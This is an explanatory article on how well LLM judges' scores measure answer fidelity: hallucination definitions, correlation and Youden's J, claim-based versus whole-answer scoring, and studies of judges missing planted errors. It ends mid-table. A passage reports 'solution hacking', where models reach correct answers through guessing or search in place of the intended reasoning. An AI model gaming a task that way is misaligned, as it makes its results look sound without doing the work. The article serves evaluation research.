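# How reliable an LLM judge's numeric scores are as a measure of answer fidelity

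## Judge scores, fidelity and hallucination counts

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and an LLM judge is one prompted to grade another model's answers. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that every model answers, and many benchmarks now use an LLM judge to grade the answers. The benchmark's makers average the judge's grades into one score per model, and readers tend to treat that score as a sign of how accurate and well reasoned the model's answers are.

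The main reason to use an LLM judge is to save time and money. If eight models each answer 200 questions, one person checking the 1,600 answers at five minutes each would need more than three working weeks. In *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) call human evaluation the gold standard, but also slow, expensive and prone to subjective variation. Older automatic measures are cheap, but many of them only count the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text, so a synonym counts as a mistake. In the studies that Malin and his co-authors reviewed, an LLM evaluator commonly correlated best with human judgement.

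A judge receives a grading criterion and something to grade. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) notes that this may be a single answer, a pair or a longer list. The judge may also receive a reference answer, which is a known correct answer. It returns a score, a label or a ranking, often with a written explanation. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge sees a question and a response, writes an analysis and then gives a whole-number rating from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". Because the rating combines all three qualities, a reader can't tell which of them lowered a score of 7. The grader in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* has a narrower job. It receives a model's answer and the reference answer, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted".

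### What fidelity can mean

Fidelity is the extent to which an answer's statements are true, or supported by a given source, and its reasoning is valid. An answer can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Whether an answer is true and whether its source supports it are separate questions. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town. If a user asks where the games were according to the document and the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but contradicts its source. Conversely, *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model that accurately repeats a mistake in its source gives a fully supported but false answer. Which test matters depends on the task, since a summary should match its document, whereas a reply to a general-knowledge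 question should match the facts.

Agreement with a reference answer is another separate test. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines two criteria. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific claim that is false. Suppose the question is "Who painted *The Night Watch*?" and the reference answer is "Rembrandt". Both criteria pass "Rembrandt" and fail "Vermeer" and "Rembrandt, in 1742". They disagree on "Rembrandt, in 1642", because the date is true but the reference doesn't include it, so a judge applying reference faithfulness will fail the answer.

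Reference answers can also be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

The same study shows that models can reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Three frontier models wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 of the questions, and the researchers labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. Of the 154 solutions with correct final answers, 24, about one in six, contained a false step. In an example from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model sets up the wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, x = 73, so a judge that compares only final answers would pass the solution.

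### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarization then applied it to anything the source document did not support, true or not, and later authors extended it to factual error in general. Bang and colleagues limit the term to output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. By their definition, a model whose training data stop in 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host.

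Researchers still use the term "hallucination" loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Most of the difficulty in counting hallucinations comes from refusals, hedged errors, and correct answers that include a false detail.

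Most definitions of hallucination exclude refusals because a refusal makes no false statement, but refusals still affect the hallucination rate. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave answers that matched the reference 38.8% of the time, yet their hallucination rates were 30.0% and 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer more often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute much of the guessing that persists in current models to grading that gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Published hallucination rates also use different denominators. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide wrong answers by all the questions that a model did not get fully right, which gives GPT-5 (high) a rate of 81% alongside 39% accuracy. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides by all questions, which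 would give the same model a rate of about 49%.

Researchers disagree more about hedged errors. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, told their annotators to count a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an error, not a hallucination, because the model does not present it as fact. This exemption did not cover answers that begin "many people believe". Liu and colleagues would exclude "X is likely true" from their definition of hallucination unless the model makes a checkable claim, such as a 70% probability. Kim and colleagues also separate expressed uncertainty from hallucination, but their formal label applies to the question, not to each answer. If a model never gets a question right and hedges on at least one rewording of it, they classify the question as uncertainty, even though the original answer may have been confidently wrong.

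Researchers disagree on how to label an answer with a false detail, such as the earlier example "Rembrandt, in 1742". Valjakka and colleagues label the whole answer a hallucination, while Alansari and Luqman label it "no hallucination" and record the wrong date separately as a partial hallucination. Counting statements instead of answers avoids this dispute. An answer's hallucination count is the number of false or unsupported statements that people or a model find in it.

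### Eight models and 200 questions

Suppose eight models, A to H, take a benchmark of 200 general-knowledge questions. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and a model's overall score is the average across its answers. Separately, someone counts every false statement in the answers, excluding refusals and openly hedged guesses.

| Model | Overall score | Hallucination count, 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
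| A | 8.4 | 46 |
| B | 8.1 | 70 |
| C | 7.9 | 58 |
| D | 7.4 | 96 |
| E | 7.0 | 82 |
| F | 6.6 | 130 |
| G | 6.1 | 118 |
| H | 5.7 | 160 |

Higher scores go with fewer hallucinations, and a correlation coefficient puts a number on how closely. All the usual coefficients run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association. Pearson's r works on the values themselves. For each model, take the distance of its score from the average score (7.15) and of its count from the average count (95), and multiply the two. Add up the products, then divide by a term that removes the units:

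r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²] = −248.2 / √(6.62 × 10,544) ≈ −0.94

Spearman's ρ applies Pearson's formula to the models' ranks and comes to −0.93 here. Kendall's τ compares the eight models in all 28 possible pairs. In 25 pairs the model with the higher score has the lower count, and in three (B and C, D and E, F and G) it has the higher count, so τ = (3 − 25)/28 ≈ −0.79. Unlike Pearson's r, both coefficients depend only on the models' order. If H had made 400 false statements instead of 160, r would weaken to −0.76, but ρ and τ would not change, because H already ranked last.

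None of the three coefficients shows whether the judge is too harsh on every model. Subtracting two points from every score in the table would leave all three unchanged. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a real case, also with eight models. On one reasoning task, an LLM judge and an automatic scorer ranked the models almost identically (ρ = 0.93), but the judge scored every model lower, by 0.05 to 0.29. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), which found judge–expert correlations from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, recommends interpreting correlation and agreement separately for this reason.

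### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement noise. If a judge's scores have a variance of 4 across answers, and grading the same answers again shows that 1 of those 4 units is chance, reliability is 3/4. Validity is whether the score measures fidelity rather than something else, such as fluency or length. A judge that rewards only length would give the same answer the same score every time and separate wordy models from terse ones perfectly, so its reliability would be close to 1, but its scores would be useless as a measure of fidelity. Chehbouni and colleagues explain that random error reduces reliability, while systematic error reduces validity.

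Real judges can show a milder form of the same fault. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims overreached their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed what the claim asserted, and human annotators confirmed the direction of the change. When set to comparable levels of stability, the judges kept their verdict under 94.5% of the harmless edits, which alone would have made them look excellent, but changed it under only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning.

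Scores can also be invalid because the judge measures something other than what the researchers intended. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study in which AI agents worked together and a judge looked for any statement incompatible with the facts. An agent that reported a teammate's mistake had to state the mistake, so the judge marked the honest report as a hallucination. Three capable judges reproduced the problem when the researchers scored them the same way, so a better model would not have helped.

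### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

When people have established which answers are correct, a judge's pass/fail verdicts can be measured by their sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. (Yeadon and colleagues swap these terms because their monitors are meant to detect errors, so their sensitivity is the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flags.) Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers at the same rate.

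Suppose humans label 70 of 100 answers correct. A judge passes 63 of those 70 and fails 18 of the 30 incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90, its specificity is 0.60 and its J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0.50. A second judge that passes every answer agrees with the human labels on 70 of the 100, but its specificity and J are both 0.

Counts published by Valjakka and colleagues show that J can depend heavily on the judge's instructions. They had human labels for 300 answers by the model Mistral-7B, 147 of them factually correct, and GPT-5.4 judged the same answers under two prompts. With a prompt based on faithfulness to the reference, it rejected 144 of the 147 correct answers and every incorrect one, which gives a J of about 0.02. With a prompt that told it to distinguish claims that contradict the reference from claims that are only absent from it, it rejected 40 correct answers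 and accepted 17 incorrect ones, which gives a J of about 0.62.

### What the correlation leaves open

A correlation of −0.94 between a judge's scores and hallucination counts is some evidence that the judge measures fidelity, because the two can diverge. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, OpenAI's o3 was among the best performers but hallucinated in 10 of its 15 answers. Several models that hallucinated less scored lower, mostly because they left things out.

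How to interpret a correlation between higher scores and fewer hallucinations depends heavily on who counted the hallucinations. In *Latent Performance Profiling*, one judge, Claude Opus 4.8, supplied both the reliability ratings and the hallucination ratings of the eight models. If a judge that supplies both fails to detect a plausible falsehood, the score goes up and the count goes down. This shared error strengthens the correlation even though the answer is no more accurate. A human count removes the shared error, but a common cause such as answer length could still push scores and counts in opposite directions. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show how much of the pattern would appear even if the judge detected very few false statements.

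## How an answer is turned into a score or a count

An LLM judge can grade an answer in two main ways. In whole-answer scoring, it gives the answer a single number based on a rubric, a written set of grading criteria. In claim-by-claim scoring, it splits the answer into separate factual claims and checks each one, and the score is the fraction of claims that are supported. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls these approaches holistic and atomic, and places between them an analytic approach, in which the judge rates several qualities separately. Whole-answer and claim-by-claim scoring can rank the same two answers differently, and either can disagree with a hallucination count.

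### Scoring the whole answer

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) used whole-answer scoring to test a training method meant to make models more factual. They gave their judge, GPT-4o-mini, a question and an answer, but no source or reference answer. In the prompt, they described the judge as "NOT a harsh critic" and asked it for one number from 0 to 10.

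| Score | Meaning in the rubric |
|---|---|
| 10 | Completely correct |
| 8–9 | Mostly correct, with minor inaccuracies |
| 6–7 | Generally factual, with some issues |
| 4–5 | Noticeable problems, partly incorrect |
| 0–3 | Major errors or hallucinations |

The researchers averaged these numbers into a factuality score for each model. They also reported a hallucination rate, which is the share of answers that scored below 5. The rubric describes a 4 and a 5 in the same words, but only the 4 counts as a hallucination. An answer with a false statement can also score 8 and not be counted. The rate is therefore the share of answers that the judge considered seriously wrong, which may be much lower than the share that contain a hallucination.

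The average score and the hallucination rate come from the same scores, but one can improve while the other gets worse. The researchers compared their method with standard preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kind of answer that people or other models preferred. After standard training, Gemma-2-9B's average rose slightly, from 8.00 to 8.04, but its hallucination rate rose from 7.2% to 9.2%. More answers scored below 5, but higher scores on other answers offset them in the average.

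The same model can also apply a very different standard under another prompt. To label their training data, Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark an answer as hallucinated if it contained any factual error, unverifiable statement or vague reasoning, or omitted a critical fact. An answer with one small error could score 8 in the evaluation and still be labeled hallucinated under this prompt.

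Refusals also complicate scoring. In one published example, a model declined to help with a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, and the judge gave it 9 for factuality. A model that complied got 1 because its response promoted "illegal and unethical actions". Neither grade depends much on how many false statements the response made.

Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, a page in the documentation of an evaluation library, describes another whole-answer score, answer accuracy, which requires a reference answer. The judge gives 4 if the response matches the reference exactly, 2 if it matches partly, and 0 if it is inaccurate or does not address the same question. A second prompt then swaps the response and the reference, since the order of two texts can sway a judge. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used this metric to compare 54 judges and give the formula, where S₁ and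 S₂ are the two ratings:

answer accuracy = ½ × (S₁/4 + S₂/4)

Ratings of 4 and 2 give (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A score of 0.5 is harder to interpret because it may come from two ratings of 2, where the judge found a partial match both times, or from a 4 and a 0, where the judge reversed its verdict when the texts changed places. If one rating is invalid, Ragas uses the other alone.

### Splitting the answer into claims

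Ragas' *Faithfulness* page gives an example of claim-by-claim scoring. The source describes Einstein as a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879, and the answer is "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879." The judge splits the answer into one claim about the place and one about the date. The source supports the place but not the date, so the score is 1/2 = 0.5. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, subtracts the share of supported claims from 1 to get a hallucination score, which would also be 0.5 here. The hallucination count is 1 because only the date is unsupported.

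The score and the count both depend on how finely the judge splits the text into claims. Ragas' *Factual Correctness* metric controls this with a setting called atomicity. A sentence that describes Einstein as a German theoretical physicist who developed relativity and contributed to quantum mechanics becomes three claims at high atomicity and stays as one at low atomicity. If one of the three claims were false, the count of false claims would be 1 at either setting, but the share of supported claims would be 2/3 at high atomicity and 0 at low. If two were false, the count would also differ, with 2 at high atomicity and 1 at low. Another setting, coverage, controls how many of the text's details are included in the claims. Ragas' low-coverage example leaves out Marie Curie's nationality, so the judge would never check it.

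Some judges split an answer into claims but do not use the share of supported claims as the score. Under the claim-based prompt in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), the judge lists supported and unsupported claims and also gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5, but no formula connects the score to the lists. The score comes before the lists in the output format, so a judge that fills in the fields in order gives its score before listing any claims. The matching whole-answer prompt uses the same scale but adds completeness as a criterion, so the two prompts differ in more than whether the judge splits the answer.

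Claim-by-claim scoring usually takes more computation, but it lets a reader see which claims failed. Ragas' claim-based comparison with a reference needs three model calls, two to split the texts into claims and one to classify the claims, and it uses many more tokens than the two ratings used to compute answer accuracy. Whether the resulting score also tracks errors more closely has to be tested by experiment.

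### Two answers with different numbers of claims

Suppose a question asks who Marie Curie was. Answer A makes 10 claims, one of them false, and answer B makes 40 claims, three of them false. Even if a judge classifies every claim correctly, which answer ranks higher depends on the measure, because A has fewer false claims but a larger share of its claims are false (10% versus 7.5%).

| Measure | Answer A | Answer B |
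|---|---|---|
| Hallucination count | 1 | 3 |
| Supported share | 9/10 = 0.90 | 37/40 = 0.925 |
| Plausible whole-answer score | 8 | 8 |
| Hallucinated, if that means a score below 5 | No | No |

Answer A has fewer hallucinations, but a larger share of Answer B's claims are true. A judge that scores each answer as a whole may give both an 8, since "mostly correct, with minor inaccuracies" fits either. A reader who will rely on every statement may care most about the number of hallucinations, while the share of true claims is a better guide to how far to trust any one statement.

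Length affects the two measures differently. If answer A included ten more claims that were true but trivial, its supported share would rise to 19/20 = 0.95 and its count would stay at 1. Length could explain one of the mismatches in the eight-model benchmark, where model D scored higher than model E (7.4 against 7.0) despite making more false statements (96 against 82). If D's 200 answers averaged 12 claims and E's averaged 8, then 4.0% of D's claims would be false, compared with 5.1% of E's, and the judge's ranking would match the rate of false claims.

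Even the average supported share depends on how the benchmark's makers combine answers. Averaging the two answers' shares, 0.90 and 0.925, gives 0.9125, but pooling all 50 claims gives 46/50 = 0.92 because the longer answer then has more weight.

Omissions affect neither the count nor the supported share. Cutting answer B down to ten true claims would bring its count to 0 and its share to 1.0, even if the cuts removed both of Curie's Nobel Prizes. To penalise omissions, a judge needs some idea of what the answer should contain. Ragas takes this from the reference. In its example, the response places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and the reference adds that the tower is 1,000 feet high. Precision, the share of the response's claims that appear in the reference, is 1. Recall, the share of the reference's claims that appear in the response, is 1/2. The default score, F1, combines the two:

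F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

A count also doesn't reflect how serious each error is. Misdating one of Curie's prizes by a year counts as one false claim, and so does crediting her with the discovery of penicillin. A judge that scores the whole answer can treat these errors differently, and the 0–10 rubric provides for this by separating "minor inaccuracies" from "major errors". But the rubric defines neither term, so the penalty for a given mistake depends on the judge.

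### Different faults behind one number

The F1 score of 0.67 in the Eiffel Tower example reflects an omission, but an invented claim can produce the same score. If the reference contained only the tower's location and the response added a made-up height, precision would be 1/2, recall would be 1 and F1 would again be 0.67. Similarly, answer accuracy gives 0 both to a false answer and to one that doesn't address the question. The human annotators in the study by Han and colleagues used a matching scale, on which 0 meant either a failure to answer or a factual conflict. A model that often scores 0 may therefore be inventing facts or declining to guess.

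Composite scores make this harder to untangle. Cherif combines three quantities:

HalluScore = (1 − e)^0.4 × c^0.3 × (1 − f)^0.3

Here e is the share of claims that contradict verified facts, f is the share with no traceable source, and c is coherence, measured by how similar the answer's sentences are to one another. High coherence can offset a large share of unsourced claims. If two answers have no contradicted claims, one with 40% unsourced claims and coherence of 0.9 gets the same score, about 0.83, as one with 10% unsourced claims and coherence of 0.6. In Cherif's tests on small models, the composite score correlated only weakly with automated measures of quality (r = 0.103).

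Reporting each quality separately avoids the problem in principle. But if a judge rates all the qualities at once, one general impression may influence every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect.

### Correct answers reached by shortcuts

A correct final answer can rest on a false step, as Yeadon and colleagues found. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for a related fault they call solution hacking, in which a model guesses, searches or generalises from a few cases instead of doing the reasoning the problem is meant to test. A panel of LLM judges examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The panel flagged 8.2% to 44.1% of the correct answers as hacked, depending on which model produced them.

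Leaving out correct answers with flagged shortcuts changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 48.1%, but only 38.0% of its solutions were both correct and free of flagged shortcuts. That put it third, behind Kimi-K3 at 41.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.4%.

Checking each claim may not expose a shortcut, because every statement in the solution can be true. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because the search replaced the intended number theory. However, a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right. Their figures therefore include some sound solutions that avoid the skill under test, as well as unsound ones, such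 as a general formula inferred from a few cases.

On 300 solutions labelled by experts with PhDs, the panel missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Misses outnumbered false alarms in this set, so Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. This may not hold for every model, because at these error rates false alarms outnumber misses when fewer than about 30% of solutions are hacked. The false-alarm rate seems to be lower on easy problems, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions.

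Asking the judge to grade the reasoning directly may not solve the problem. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that checking an answer and checking its reasoning require much of the same knowledge, so a judge that can't check the answer may not be able to check the reasoning either.

### What the judge is shown

A judge may see a source, a reference answer, both or neither. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave the same judge different material. In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its retrieved passages did not give enough information. When the judge saw only this reply, it found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

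The researchers then tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for a judge that can't tell the two kinds of claim apart. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Youden's J rose from at most 0.17 to at least 0.55. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for a missing source.

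A reference answer is not always a good substitute. The table gives one judge's balanced accuracy at spotting errors in news summaries and at spotting wrong answers to questions with a single correct answer.

| Material shown with the answer | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
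| Both | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

On the news summaries, giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the article raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because a reference is only one of many good summaries, so a true sentence that it leaves out looks unsupported, like the correct date in "Rembrandt, in 1642". When a question has one correct answer, a correct response repeats the reference and is easy to pass. The summary figures come from one judge and one dataset, and they depend on another model to match the errors the judge reported to the sentences. The conditions ranked in the same order under a stricter matching rule.

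Judging without the source can distort a hallucination count even more than a score. A judge asked to list the errors in answers that contained none made an average of 12.4 complaints per answer without the source and 7.5 with it. Given the source for a different question, it made 20.9. These figures are inflated because they combine three runs of the judge. Even so, a long list of supposed hallucinations from a judge without the source is weak evidence that an answer contains any.

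The judge may not need the whole source. In a related test, it found 90.8% of the marked errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, and 92.7% when given the full source. With only the selected sentences, false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

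## Whether scores fall when facts or reasoning get worse

One direct test of a judge is to add errors to an answer of known quality and see whether the score falls. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, did this with 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches whose long answers mostly come from Wikipedia. For each question, a language model paraphrased the reference answer and then altered its facts in four steps, producing five versions that ranged from A0, with every fact intact, to A4, with about a fifth intact.

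In one example, the question is who the United States won its independence from, and A0 is a short paragraph about Independence Day. A1 moves the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5. A2 also changes the year from 1776 to 1781, A3 turns the federal holiday into an unofficial event, and A4 replaces British rule with Spanish rule.

Six judges scored each version as a whole, given the reference answer. The researchers also tried Ragas' method, which compares the claims in an answer with the reference, and a cheaper variant. A reliable score should fall as corruption increases, so the ideal correlation between the two is −1.

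| Method | Model | Pearson's r | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Whole answer | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Whole answer | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Whole answer | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Whole answer | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Whole answer | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Claims (Ragas) | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
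| Claims (variant) | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claims (variant) | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

All six judges tended to give lower scores to more corrupted answers, but the claim-based scores followed the corruption more closely. The Ragas score fell steadily from 1 at A0 to about 0.2 at A4, which matches the share of facts that survived. Scores from Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade against rubrics, fell much less steeply. It often marked down correct answers and was too lenient with wrong ones.

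### Claim checking compared with whole-answer scoring

Gharsallah and her co-authors conclude that claim-based methods significantly outperform LLM judges. But the gap between Ragas's −0.87 and the judges' −0.62 to −0.74 exaggerates the difference, because Ragas ran on GPT-4o-mini and the judges were open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The closest comparison is Llama 3.3 70B, which reached −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 in the claim-based variant. The 95% confidence intervals, −0.78 to −0.70 and −0.86 to −0.80, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison still changes more than the method, because in the claim-based variant Llama only split the texts into claims, and a second, smaller model, trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another, checked them.

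The design also favours claim checking. The researchers set the level of corruption by how many facts they altered, which is close to what a claim-based score measures. A judge of the whole answer may reasonably weigh the errors differently. In the Independence Day example, A0 to A3 all give the right answer, British rule, and A4 does not. A judge that scored mainly on whether the question was answered correctly might give the five versions 9, 8, 8, 7 and 1, for a Pearson correlation of −0.84. A strict judge that treated any false statement as serious might give 10, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Those scores are in perfect order, but the correlation is only −0.88 because Pearson's r also depends on how even the steps are. Kendall's τ depends only on order, and on that measure Llama's gap is −0.86 against −0.94.

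Some of the planted errors are also easier to spot than they should be. A1 dates the Declaration to August 5 but still places the vote for independence "two days earlier, on July 2", so a careful reader could find the mistake without a reference. Two evaluators compared 80 of the model's alterations with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and had no overall preference in 66 cases. That suggests the model's alterations were about as suitable as the expert's, but the evaluators' individual choices agreed little more than chance would predict (Cohen's κ = 0.113, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

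Claim checking seems to work less well on errors that models made on their own. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) asked judges whether summaries contained hallucinations and compared their verdicts with human labels from four datasets. Each judge either checked a list of claims, using a prompt from Ragas, or read the whole summary, using one of two other prompts. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over the datasets; chance is 50%.

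| Judge | Claim by claim | Whole summary, prompt 1 | Whole summary, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini (high) | 72.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |

Splitting the summary into claims helped the small Llama model a great deal, but the three stronger judges did slightly better when they read the whole summary. Llama 3.3 70B did the splitting for every judge, so the small model had help from a stronger one. Llama 3.3 70B itself tracked planted errors better as part of a claim-based method, but it found real hallucinations slightly better when it read the whole text. The tasks differ, since the first uses a graded score and the second a yes-or-no answer, but claim checking does not seem to be better in general.

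### Errors that leave the score unchanged

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) measured more directly how often a judge misses a single error, which a correlation over five levels of damage does not show. They used language models and human reviewers to make 2,400 altered versions of GPT-4-Turbo's answers to 500 prompts. Of these, 1,884 were worse than the original answer, and the other 516 had harmless edits, such as paraphrases that kept every detail. Of the 483 versions with factual errors, 69 left out an important fact. Others changed a date (1987 to 1887) or turned a fact into its opposite.

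The researchers counted how often the altered answer got the same score as the original when the judge had no reference, and how often it got full marks when the judge had one. A good judge should have low rates for the two kinds of error and a high rate for harmless edits.

| Judge and prompt | What the figures count | Factual errors | Reasoning errors | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, explanation and score | Same score | 54% | 25% | 71% |
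| GPT-4-Turbo, with a rubric | Same score | 73% | 33% | 96% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with a reference | Full marks | 11% | 4% | 63% |
| Llama 3 70B, with a reference | Full marks | 1% | 5% | 13% |

Under the simplest of these prompts, GPT-4-Turbo did not change its score for more than half of the factual errors. A reference answer seems to help a lot, but part of the fall from 54% to 11% comes from the change of measure. If a judge gives both the original and the damaged answer 8 out of 10, the first measure counts the error as missed and the second does not.

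GPT-4-Turbo missed more factual errors with the rubric than with the simpler prompt (73% against 54%), which Doddapaneni and colleagues take as a sign that detailed instructions may not help a judge find subtle mistakes. But the simpler prompt's scores also changed after 29% of the harmless edits, so part of its apparent sensitivity was noise. The gap between how often scores changed for factual errors and for harmless edits was 17 percentage points with the simpler prompt and 23 points with the rubric. The rubric's scale also ran only from 1 to 3, which left little room to penalise a small error, and a scale from 1 to 5 worked slightly better.

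Llama 3 70B rarely gave full marks, even to answers with only harmless edits. It gave them to 13% of those answers and to 1% of the answers with factual errors. If full marks count as a pass, its Youden's J is about 0.13 − 0.01 = 0.12, against 0.63 − 0.11 = 0.52 for GPT-4-Turbo. These figures are rough because the harmless edits came from all kinds of tasks, not only factual questions.

Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation without lowering the score. Reading the explanations therefore reveals some of the errors that did not affect the score, but the researchers found that most of these errors were missing from the explanations too.

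In their study of overclaiming, Chen and colleagues applied a stricter two-sided test, using both harmless edits and edits that changed a claim's meaning. Seven judges graded how well each claim matched its evidence, and the researchers used a separate cut-off for each judge to turn its grades into verdicts. They set the cut-offs so that verdicts stayed the same after at least 90% of the harmless edits, which meant a judge could not appear sensitive just by being erratic. They present testing judges' sensitivity to changes in meaning as new, but Doddapaneni and his co-authors had tested judges with both kinds of edit two years earlier, though without matching the judges for stability.

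The judges detected some changes of meaning much more often than others. Suppose the evidence supports "the method may improve performance in this basin". When an edit widened the claim, for example to "all basins", the judges changed their verdict 38.3% of the time. When an edit made the claim more confident, as in "substantially and consistently improves performance", they changed it 26.2% of the time. They detected a stronger quantifier, such as "all" in place of "some", 44.5% of the time, but the removal of a hedge only 21.0% of the time. Some definitions of hallucination exempt a wrong answer if it is hedged, and a judge that often misses hedges can't apply those definitions consistently.

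These results have limits as evidence about fidelity. The test does not measure whether judges notice falsehoods, because a claim can go beyond its evidence and still be true. A grade can also fall without crossing the cut-off, which would change a 0–10 score but not the verdict. The overall average is 31.9%, but results range from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the seven models are small or low-cost, so larger ones may do better.

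### Errors in the reasoning

In the 2024 tests, GPT-4-Turbo missed 25% of reasoning errors and 54% of factual errors when it had no reference. This does not show that judges are good at assessing logic, because the planted reasoning errors were mostly wrong calculations, miscopied numbers, wrong units and wrong formulas, and a judge can find many of these by redoing the calculation. Hidden shortcuts, like those Ren and colleagues looked for, are harder to find.

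*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on medical reasoning. The researchers made five versions of each of 40 rare cases, from the full case report to one without the most useful clues. GPT-4o-mini and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B wrote out their reasoning and gave a diagnosis. Two physicians and two senior medical interns then rated the answers from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, including accuracy of the diagnosis, quality of the reasoning and clarity of the writing.

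The researchers collected 142 failures, which were cases the experts rated 0.25 or less. They gave four LLM judges the full case, the rubric, the model's answer and the correct diagnosis, and counted how often a judge rated a failure 0.75 or more.

| Judge | Failures with a valid score | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |
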